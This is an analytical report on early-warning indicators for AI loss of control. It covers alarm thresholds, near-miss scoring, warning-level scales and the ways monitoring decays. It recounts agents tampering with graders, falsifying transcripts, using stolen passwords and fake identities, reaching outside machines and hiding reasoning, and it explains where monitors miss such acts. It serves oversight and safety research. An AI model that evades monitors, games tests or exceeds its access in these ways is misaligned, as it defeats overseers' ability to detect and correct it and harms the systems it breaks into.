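Someone who checks an indicator still needs a threshold at which to act. The form for event A1 in the example tree set this threshold at 50 gigabytes leaving the weight store within 24 hours, but included no reason for choosing 50 rather than 10 or 500.

The time needed to respond limits how high the threshold can be. At one gigabit per second, an agent can copy out 7.5 gigabytes every minute. If the developer takes 41 minutes to stop it, as in the example of the late pause, another 308 gigabytes will leave after the alarm. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold therefore has to be below about 690 gigabytes, and well below that if part of the weights would be useful to a thief.

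How low a threshold can be set depends on how often ordinary traffic would exceed it. Suppose last year's logs show legitimate transfers above 10 gigabytes on 60 days, above 50 on four days and above 200 on one. A threshold of 10 would cause more than one false alarm a week. Raising it from 50 to 200 would prevent three false alarms a year but shorten the lead time by 20 minutes, so 50 is a sensible choice.

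The right value also depends on what the alarm triggers. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, L is the loss that an action would prevent and C is the cost of the action, then the action is worth taking when

p > C ÷ L

Suppose a harmful run by an agent does $100,000 of damage on average. Pausing one run costs $20, so it is worth doing if the alarm has more than a 0.02% chance of being true. Replacing every password the run could have reached costs $10,000, so it is worth doing only if that chance is more than 10%. The developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each action. The rule is less helpful for catastrophes, because a large enough loss would justify almost any action on almost any alarm.

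### A million runs a day

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Although the detector flags only one harmless run in a thousand, an alarm has just a 0.9% chance of being true. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take 21 people working eight hours a day. Catching every harmful run would add only one true alarm, so the developer needs to reduce the false ones.

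A second check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones leaves about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. The chance that an alarm is true rises to 45%, and a person can review all 18 in about three hours. But the two checks together now miss two of the ten harmful runs.

Under the cost rule, the first detector is good enough to pause a run automatically. The thousand false pauses would cost about $20,000 a day, while stopping nine harmful runs could prevent $900,000 of damage. Replacing passwords should wait for the second check.

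The calculation is correct only if the second check's error rates hold for runs the first detector has flagged. If the developer measured those rates on ordinary runs, it is assuming that the two checks err independently, both among harmful runs and among harmless ones. This is often false. Legitimate security work can look like an attack to both checks, especially if both are language models reading the same transcript. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 200 would remain, and each remaining alarm would have a 4% chance of being true. The developer should measure the second check on flagged runs and base it on different evidence, such as a network log.

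### Scoring a near miss

Most true alarms will concern events that stopped short of disaster, and someone has to judge how serious each one was. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that calculates how likely an incident was to become an accident, given the failures that occurred. Safeguards that worked are still assigned their usual probability of failing, so a lucky outcome doesn't lower the estimate.

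Suppose a reactor loses outside power and only one of its two emergency generators starts, but nothing else goes wrong. If the working generator fails 2% of the time and the remaining ways of cooling the core fail 5% of the time, the incident scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The Commission counts a score of one in a million or more as a precursor and one in a thousand or more as a significant precursor.

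In the example tree, the top event T has a probability of about 0.0033. Once the weights have left the network (A), T requires only computing power (0.44) and a failed shutdown (0.25), so the score is 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11. The score would still be 0.11 if the developer shut the copy down within an hour.

This score assumes that the remaining events are independent of the first. In the version of the tree with a 10% chance that the model is unusually strong, the theft of the weights is evidence of strength and raises that chance to 67%, which makes the score about 51%. An analyst who uses the original figures for the remaining safeguards could therefore greatly underestimate how close the developer came.

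The score also depends on the end state. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents gained control of outside machines, but there was no sign that model weights had been exfiltrated. Treating only the computing power condition as met raises T from 0.0033 to 0.0075. In the covert coordination tree, however, all five conditions had been met, and the attack fell short of the scenario only in the harm it caused.

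Near misses can be easy to overlook when a model gives up. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the sandbox weakness behind the July attack and abandoned the attempt. An analyst scoring that event would have assumed the weakness was present and estimated how likely a more persistent model was to exploit it.

### How far the July attack went

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, judged the attack by a different measure. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with reward hacks from six months earlier, in which models cheated to get better scores. Compared with those, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The current version, edited on 30 August, adds that the route to this would first involve a takeover of the AI company. A reader's comment quotes what appears to be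 the original sentence, which doesn't mention a route.

The 50% means halfway between the earlier cheating and a takeover. Cotra measures that distance by the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and time horizon of their goals, and their deceptiveness. These are all propensities. Cotra treats capability separately, and expects that frontier agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months.

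A near-miss score would instead need a probability for each remaining step. In Cotra's account, agents would have to establish the deployment, weaken the monitoring, bring in newer models, gain control of the company's work and finally exploit governments' dependence on AI. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, a takeover would follow about 3% of the time. The figure is illustrative, but it shows that an incident can be more than halfway to a takeover on Cotra's measure and still be unlikely to lead to one.

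Even with probabilities, "halfway" depends on the scale. Losing the weights raises the probability of T from 0.0033 to 0.11. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance, that is 61% of the way to certainty, although the probability is still only 11%.

Cotra's measure is more useful for describing the speed of change. If agents went in six months from individually editing test files to attacking a company in a group of about 700, another jump of that size could be dangerous. But the percentage depends on the starting point, and there is no agreed way to combine cooperation and deceptiveness into one distance, so a developer couldn't use the measure to set an alarm.

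### The warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale that is meant for decisions. It has six levels, which classify incidents mainly by how agents behave and where:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production (real use) |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator |
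| 3, high | A consistent pattern across production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI system successfully pursuing misaligned goals, with effects that cascade through critical infrastructure |

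In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4.

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because they had reached real systems and converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That level was already too low under the published criteria. Two indicators in one system meet a criterion for Level 3, and in the same analysis the institute found two in the Hugging Face attack. Three in a single case meet a criterion for Level 4, and the institute found three in the AISI test where an agent used fake identities to press for the approval of malicious code.

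METR published its findings on 26 August. The table compares those findings and the other incidents known by then with the criteria for Levels 3 and 4.

| Criterion | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: consistent pattern across production incidents | Models from two developers reached real systems during security tests | Yes, if real systems reached during a test count as production |
| Level 3: two or more indicators in the same system | Agents used stolen passwords and coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, which the scale counts as manipulation | Yes |
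| Level 3: more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Yes |
| Level 4: widespread production incidents | The known incidents came from a small number of tests | No |
| Level 4: three or more indicators in a single case | Resource acquisition, manipulation and goal misgeneralisation | Yes |
| Level 4: strategic concealment | Agents researched ways to alter their transcripts and falsified parts of about 7% of them | Partly, since they wanted to fool an automated grader |
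| Level 4: measurable harm | Agents broke into a company and obtained internal data | Unclear, because the scale sets no minimum |
| Level 4: autonomous operation that undermines safety mechanisms | Agents worked for days on tampering with the grader and the logs | Arguably |

The evidence therefore supports at least Level 3. Whether the attack reached Level 4 depends on how to read the list of criteria, which separates most of them with semicolons and ends with "and/or". It did if any one criterion is enough, but if the first four are all necessary, it did only if the last one applies. Barrett and Baum's fault tree had the same ambiguity between AND and OR gates. Verma's question about reversibility favours Level 3, because Hugging Face could still lock the agents out.

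Later disclosures added to the evidence for a consistent pattern. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also mentions an attack on a software repository.

The number of indicators is a poor criterion for Level 4, however, because the categories overlap. Read literally, the scale would also rate the 2025 database deletion at Replit as severe. Testing the scale on past incidents before adopting it would have revealed this problem.

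Apollo Research's scale has the opposite weakness, because by the time it reaches a high level, prevention has failed. It classifies outcomes by severity and persistence, and the July attack would almost certainly count as a deviation, since its known damage was far below $1.4 billion. A scale based on damage is less likely to overrate a dramatic but minor incident. Behaviour is still the better basis for an alarm, provided the criteria don't count one act several times.

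### From an alarm to a decision

A warning level is of little use unless someone has decided what to do when it is reached. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied preparations for loss of control and found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation.

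Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and they ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who disclose risks. They also recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures in advance. Ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

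These proposals leave the thresholds open, but the summer's events support the emphasis on escalation. In June, OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board, and on-call staff decided to let the test continue. They would not have had to make that decision under a written rule that any unexplained communication between isolated agents stops the test.

For the copied-model scenario, a developer could attach an action to each observation whose probability was estimated earlier. The actions and time limits here are illustrative.

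| Observation | Chance of a real attempt | Action | Who decides, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can install itself on a new server | 1.2% | Review which agents can reach the weights | Safety team, within a week |
| Account gains access to the weights for no recorded reason | 11% | Withdraw the access until somebody explains it | Automatic, within a minute |
| Large transfer to an unapproved address | 34% | Block the transfer and pause every agent with access to the weights | Automatic block, then the on-call engineer within ten minutes |
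| Unknown server gives the same answers as the model | 97% | Alert the authorities and ask hosting companies to shut copies down | Head of security, within an hour |

The on-call engineer needs the authority to pause the agents without asking a manager first. The developer should also rehearse the response in the last row with the hosting companies, since it can't shut down their servers itself.

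If an agent's permission to operate expires unless somebody renews it, the agent will eventually stop even if nobody responds to an alarm. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) recommend this arrangement, which they call recurrent authorisation, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They point out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use afterwards.

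### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers' frameworks set thresholds for whole models or for the pace of research, rather than for single agent runs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies covered risks from AI that carries out AI research. The wording of a threshold affects which risks it covers. Google DeepMind's policy described this risk as the "misuse" of models that speed up AI progress, which doesn't obviously include a model acting without a human's instruction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in September 2025 the company added scenarios in which a misaligned model interferes with people's ability to direct or shut it down.

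People may also recognise that a model has passed a threshold only after an incident, which leaves no lead time. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the July attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

#### Met by expectation

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by allowing a threshold to be met in advance. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if automation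 plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend, if continued, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic meets the pace threshold if it observes or expects the doubling. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had reported in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation covered only that model, while the amendment concerned the company's direction.

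Thresholds should include expectations because an acceleration can take months to confirm. If a developer needs six months of benchmark results to be confident that the pace of progress has doubled, by then it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its filings. In the 26 October version, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and in the 2 November version, it added that this had happened before.

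The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation against data. METR could examine Anthropic's figures on past acceleration and dispute the company's account of them, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A developer that relies on expectation could publish a dated forecast with a range, so that others can compare it with what happens.

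It is also unclear what the alarm has changed. Anthropic says that it is "evaluating the implications". Under its existing policy, it already planned to keep records of all critical AI development at this stage and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with external review. The policy includes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone.

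*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy's third version, predicted that some readers would be upset by its move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Being able to revise it is useful if a threshold turns out to be badly chosen. But Leveson's advice to choose the action beforehand applies here too, because a company that decides on its response after the alarm has a commercial reason to choose a mild one.

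### The costs of false alarms and of waiting

False alarms waste work, and frequent ones lead reviewers to stop reacting. Responding severely to every report can also discourage reporting. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their findings might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a promptly reported near miss more leniently than one a company hides.

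80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that in July, after Hugging Face cut off the attackers, agents in a separate test got into one of OpenAI's own computing clusters using access keys that the attackers had left in a shared cache. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after that. An earlier response would have left fewer systems to clean up.

Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* argues that the incidents are easy to dismiss because they caused no consequential harm, and compares them with the warnings that reached American officials before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison supports taking near misses seriously, but those officials also received so much information that telling them to act on every warning wouldn't have helped them find the right one.

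Waiting for more evidence is reasonable while there is still time to act on it. In the weights example, the alarm goes off about 127 minutes before the transfer finishes and stopping the agent takes 41 minutes, so the developer has at most 86 minutes to investigate, and less if the response might be slow. If blocking the transfer takes only a minute, the developer should do that first and investigate afterwards, because it can restart an interrupted backup but can't recall stolen weights.

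## Why a working indicator can stop working

An alarm's threshold depends on how often the indicator appears when a scenario is under way and how often it appears otherwise. Even careful estimates of both rates can be wrong a few months later, because the models have changed. The more dangerous change is a drop in how often the indicator appears during a scenario, because it is easy to mistake for better behaviour.

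An indicator can stop working when a model recognises a test or stops leaving the trace that the indicator relied on. It also loses its value when a test becomes so easy that it no longer separates one model from another, or when people draw too strong a conclusion from a record with no events.

### The model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model doesn't always write this down, so testers also look for it in the model's internal activity.

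Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card (the developer's documentation for a model) as reporting that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

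AISI found a higher figure with a different measure. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Harmless models always pass the test, and 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it fail. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.1%. If a dangerous model would recognise the test 43% of the time and always behave well when it did, a pass would lower the chance only to 5.1%. If it would recognise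 the test 96% of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to 9.7%, and the test would be almost worthless.

Those assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The real effect of awareness is uncertain, and cheema's main objection is that Anthropic's system card gives almost no information about its direction or size. Two other studies from November suggest that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for.

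peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

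*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective moved its score substantially, and telling it a false objective moved the score in the opposite direction. The sentence peralice added may have worked because it revealed part of the objective.

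A clean result is therefore doubtful if the model could have guessed what the testers wanted. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic followed up the July incident at AISI, but that the two organisations still disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

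A bad test result is harder to dismiss than a good one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

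This kind of decay appears as a gap in behaviour between tests and real use, or between two versions of a test that differ only in what they reveal about its purpose. A developer can narrow the gap by building tests from real work. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, which has a new model continue conversations taken from real use. The realistic context seems to considerably reduce the model's awareness of being tested, but the method covers only behaviour common enough to appear in current traffic.

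### The trace disappears

Several of the indicators in the worked scenarios rely on a model's chain of thought. METR (2026) notes, in early work on testing monitors, that this written reasoning may make cheating easier to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, recommended monitoring the chain of thought but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

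A developer can damage this evidence by accident. Suppose it penalises a model in training for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

If the model takes 1,000 shortcuts both before and after the penalty, but the share it doesn't mention rises from 10% to 40%, the number visible in its reasoning falls by a third, from 900 to 600. Someone who read only the reasoning would mistake this drop for better behaviour.

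The same problem affects any indicator that is also a training target. If a developer penalises whatever a monitor flags, the model may learn to misbehave less or to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The number of flags falls in both cases. A developer could have the same effect without a penalty by training several candidate models and keeping the one the monitor flags least.

The obvious remedy is to keep some indicators out of training altogether. However, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's reasoning during training might improve safety, and that future research could show this to be worth the loss of monitorability. A developer that supervises the reasoning would need another way to detect what it used to reveal.

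Written reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it, because a model that can do more without writing has less need to reveal a plan. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems each model could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

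Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their lack of control as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

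OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both trends to how developers build models. Models that predict text better or have certain architectures can do more unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the same forecast in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. In the same article, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was unintentional.

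Monitoring a model's actions alone doesn't fully replace monitoring its reasoning. In a simulated AISI test where the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones, although the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

The clearest sign of this decay is a rise in the share of confirmed incidents that the model's reasoning never mentioned. To calculate this share, a developer needs a way to find incidents without relying on the reasoning, such as network logs or checks of finished work. Otherwise, the unmentioned incidents go uncounted and the share appears to be zero.

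### The test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the models that matter all score near the top, so it can no longer separate them. In the sabotage scenario, this can happen to tests of a model's ability to automate AI research, which determines how much damage a bad model could do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR would have needed more hard tasks to establish one from testing alone.

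Saturation made METR's indicator less independent of the developer, because METR then had to rely more on Anthropic. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background knowledge of earlier models. In November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of one demanding research task and more information from Anthropic. Both judgements may be sound, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence and could review and edit both summaries.

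A test can lose its value as an alarm before models saturate it. AISI uses two simulated cyberattacks to measure skills that an escaped model might use to take over other people's machines. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, passing a simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. An alarm set for the first success has now gone off and can't register further progress. The success rate on the industrial simulation can still rise from 30%, so it remains useful for comparing models, and AISI is building harder simulations with active defences.

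Small differences near the top of a scale can matter a lot. Suppose one model completes 97% of the steps needed to copy itself and another completes 99.5%. On a 100-step test, their scores would often be almost the same. But if a real attempt took 40 steps and any failure ended it, the first model would succeed about 30% of the time and the second about 82%.

When scores bunch together and the ranking changes with each repeat of the test, testers need longer or harder tasks. They should introduce these before the old test is saturated, so that several models have scores on both the old and new tasks.

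### Silence looks like safety

A developer that sees no events in a large number of tests may conclude that the behaviour doesn't occur. Statistics supports a weaker conclusion. If an event has probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in 3,000 test runs, the true rate may well be zero, but it could still be as high as 0.1%. For the developer in the earlier example, whose agents complete a million runs a day, that would mean about 1,000 events a day. To lower this upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million test runs without an event.

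Even this bound assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would notice every event. If any of these is false, fewer than 3,000 runs really count:

| What happens in the 3,000 clean runs | Runs that count | Events still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| The monitor would notice only 60% of events | 1,800 | 1,700 |
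| The model recognises 43% of tests and behaves well in those | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| The model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in those | 120 | 25,000 |
| Testers repeat 30 situations 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given situation | 30 | 100,000 |

The last row is easy to overlook. Repeating a situation 100 times shows how consistently the model behaves in it, but little about situations nobody tried.

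An indicator can also show no incidents because the monitoring has failed. The log may have stopped recording, the search may use the wrong pattern, or an agent may have falsified the transcript, as happened in July. Incidents can go unnoticed too if the fault tree omits a branch, because nobody is looking for that path.

AISI partly addresses this problem when it counts cheating in its own tests. It checked its monitor against examples people had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

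### AISI's study of oversight

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, 2026) examines how widespread these problems might become. It draws on a literature review, the researchers' own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that today's methods depend on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless people act to preserve them.

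The study's account of the present is fairly positive. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary, states that existing techniques largely work well for current systems and that developers could still gain from applying them more widely. But these techniques work because of features that developers could change or lose:

| Source of evidence | Why it works now | How it could weaken |
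|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text | New architectures could move the reasoning into hidden internal states |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious from the record | Tasks could become too hard for people to understand or check |
| Tests | Models have a limited ability to game them | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
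| Memory and messages between agents | Both are stored as text | Models could store memories as numbers that people can't read, or keep learning between sessions |
| Internal activity | People can interpret some of it | Training could change how a model represents ideas, so existing tools stop working |

The study identifies more than 20 such paths. Each is uncertain, and the experts disagreed on several, including whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning. They also disagreed on how much to infer from staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and on whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. But several kinds of evidence could weaken together, and some of this could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved.

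*Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to the subject that AISI published in December, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A technical report released the same day, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties tracked since May were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

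### Reasons for optimism

So far, the decline is from a fairly good starting point. Jordan Taylor, who led both AISI reports, gives the personal view in a LessWrong post about the first that people can usually catch AI systems deliberately doing bad things, for example because the chain of thought reveals it or the model admits it. Researchers can also usually find a hidden goal they have planted in a model, if the model is aware of it. Taylor adds that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch.

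Like METR's catalogue, this record leaves out undetected misbehaviour. The planted goals are better evidence because the researchers know how many there were to find, but they may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

*Monitoring Monitorability* supports the optimistic view. Across a broad set of tests, it found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions. It also found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. AISI also still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. OpenAI reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

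Tools that read a model's internal activity are also improving. Anthropic needed them to get its 43% figure, because the chain of thought wouldn't reveal awareness that a model never wrote down. Taylor notes that developers are starting to use simple probes in real products. More advanced tools help with audits, but AISI doesn't consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Outside testers need permission to use these tools on a developer's models. Apollo Research (2026) argues for giving evaluators this deeper access in tests for loss of control.

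### Keeping an indicator in working order

A developer can check an indicator regularly by planting cases with a known answer. Suppose it inserts 50 simulated incidents among ordinary transcripts each month, and the monitor catches 45 in March but only 35 in June. This drop from 90% to 70% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. If the number of genuine alarms has also fallen, the developer has reason to suspect that the monitor has become less sensitive before concluding that the models are behaving better.

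The planted cases should include disguised versions of real incidents, and the developer should replace them often. The developer must also keep them out of the monitor's training data, or the monitor may learn to recognise only the planted cases.

Each important precursor should have at least one indicator that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as a network log or a check in which someone else repeats the work. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both fail if the model stops writing its plans down. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods fail together.

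Every indicator needs a review date, and the review should happen sooner if there is a new model, a new training method, a change in agents' instructions or an incident that the indicator missed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that risk assessments include a forecast of whether the properties they rely on will last, so that a safety argument doesn't stop being valid without anyone noticing.

Outsiders could help check those forecasts. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish independently verified reports on how much step-by-step computation their models can do without writing it down. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Interviews with employees and a confidential way for staff to report errors could be enough to verify the reports without seeing the models' designs.

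The developer should decide in advance what result would count as failure. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Problem | Sign in the data | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Its behaviour changes by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt reveals the test's purpose | Stop using a clean result as evidence of safety, but keep investigating bad ones |
| The trace disappears | The reasoning fails to mention more than 20% of confirmed incidents | Stop relying on the reasoning alone and add a second source |
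| The test is saturated | Two successive models score above 95% | Introduce a harder test and run both on the next model |
| Silence is uninformative | The monitor catches fewer than 80% of planted cases | Treat new zeros as missing data until somebody repairs the monitor |

A developer can keep running an indicator after retiring it. For example, a saturated test of self-copying can still show when a smaller, cheaper model gains the same ability. But the developer should change the coverage grade as soon as the indicator stops working. If there is no replacement, the grade changes from "measured and examined now" to "no known measure", even though the test still runs every week and produces a score.
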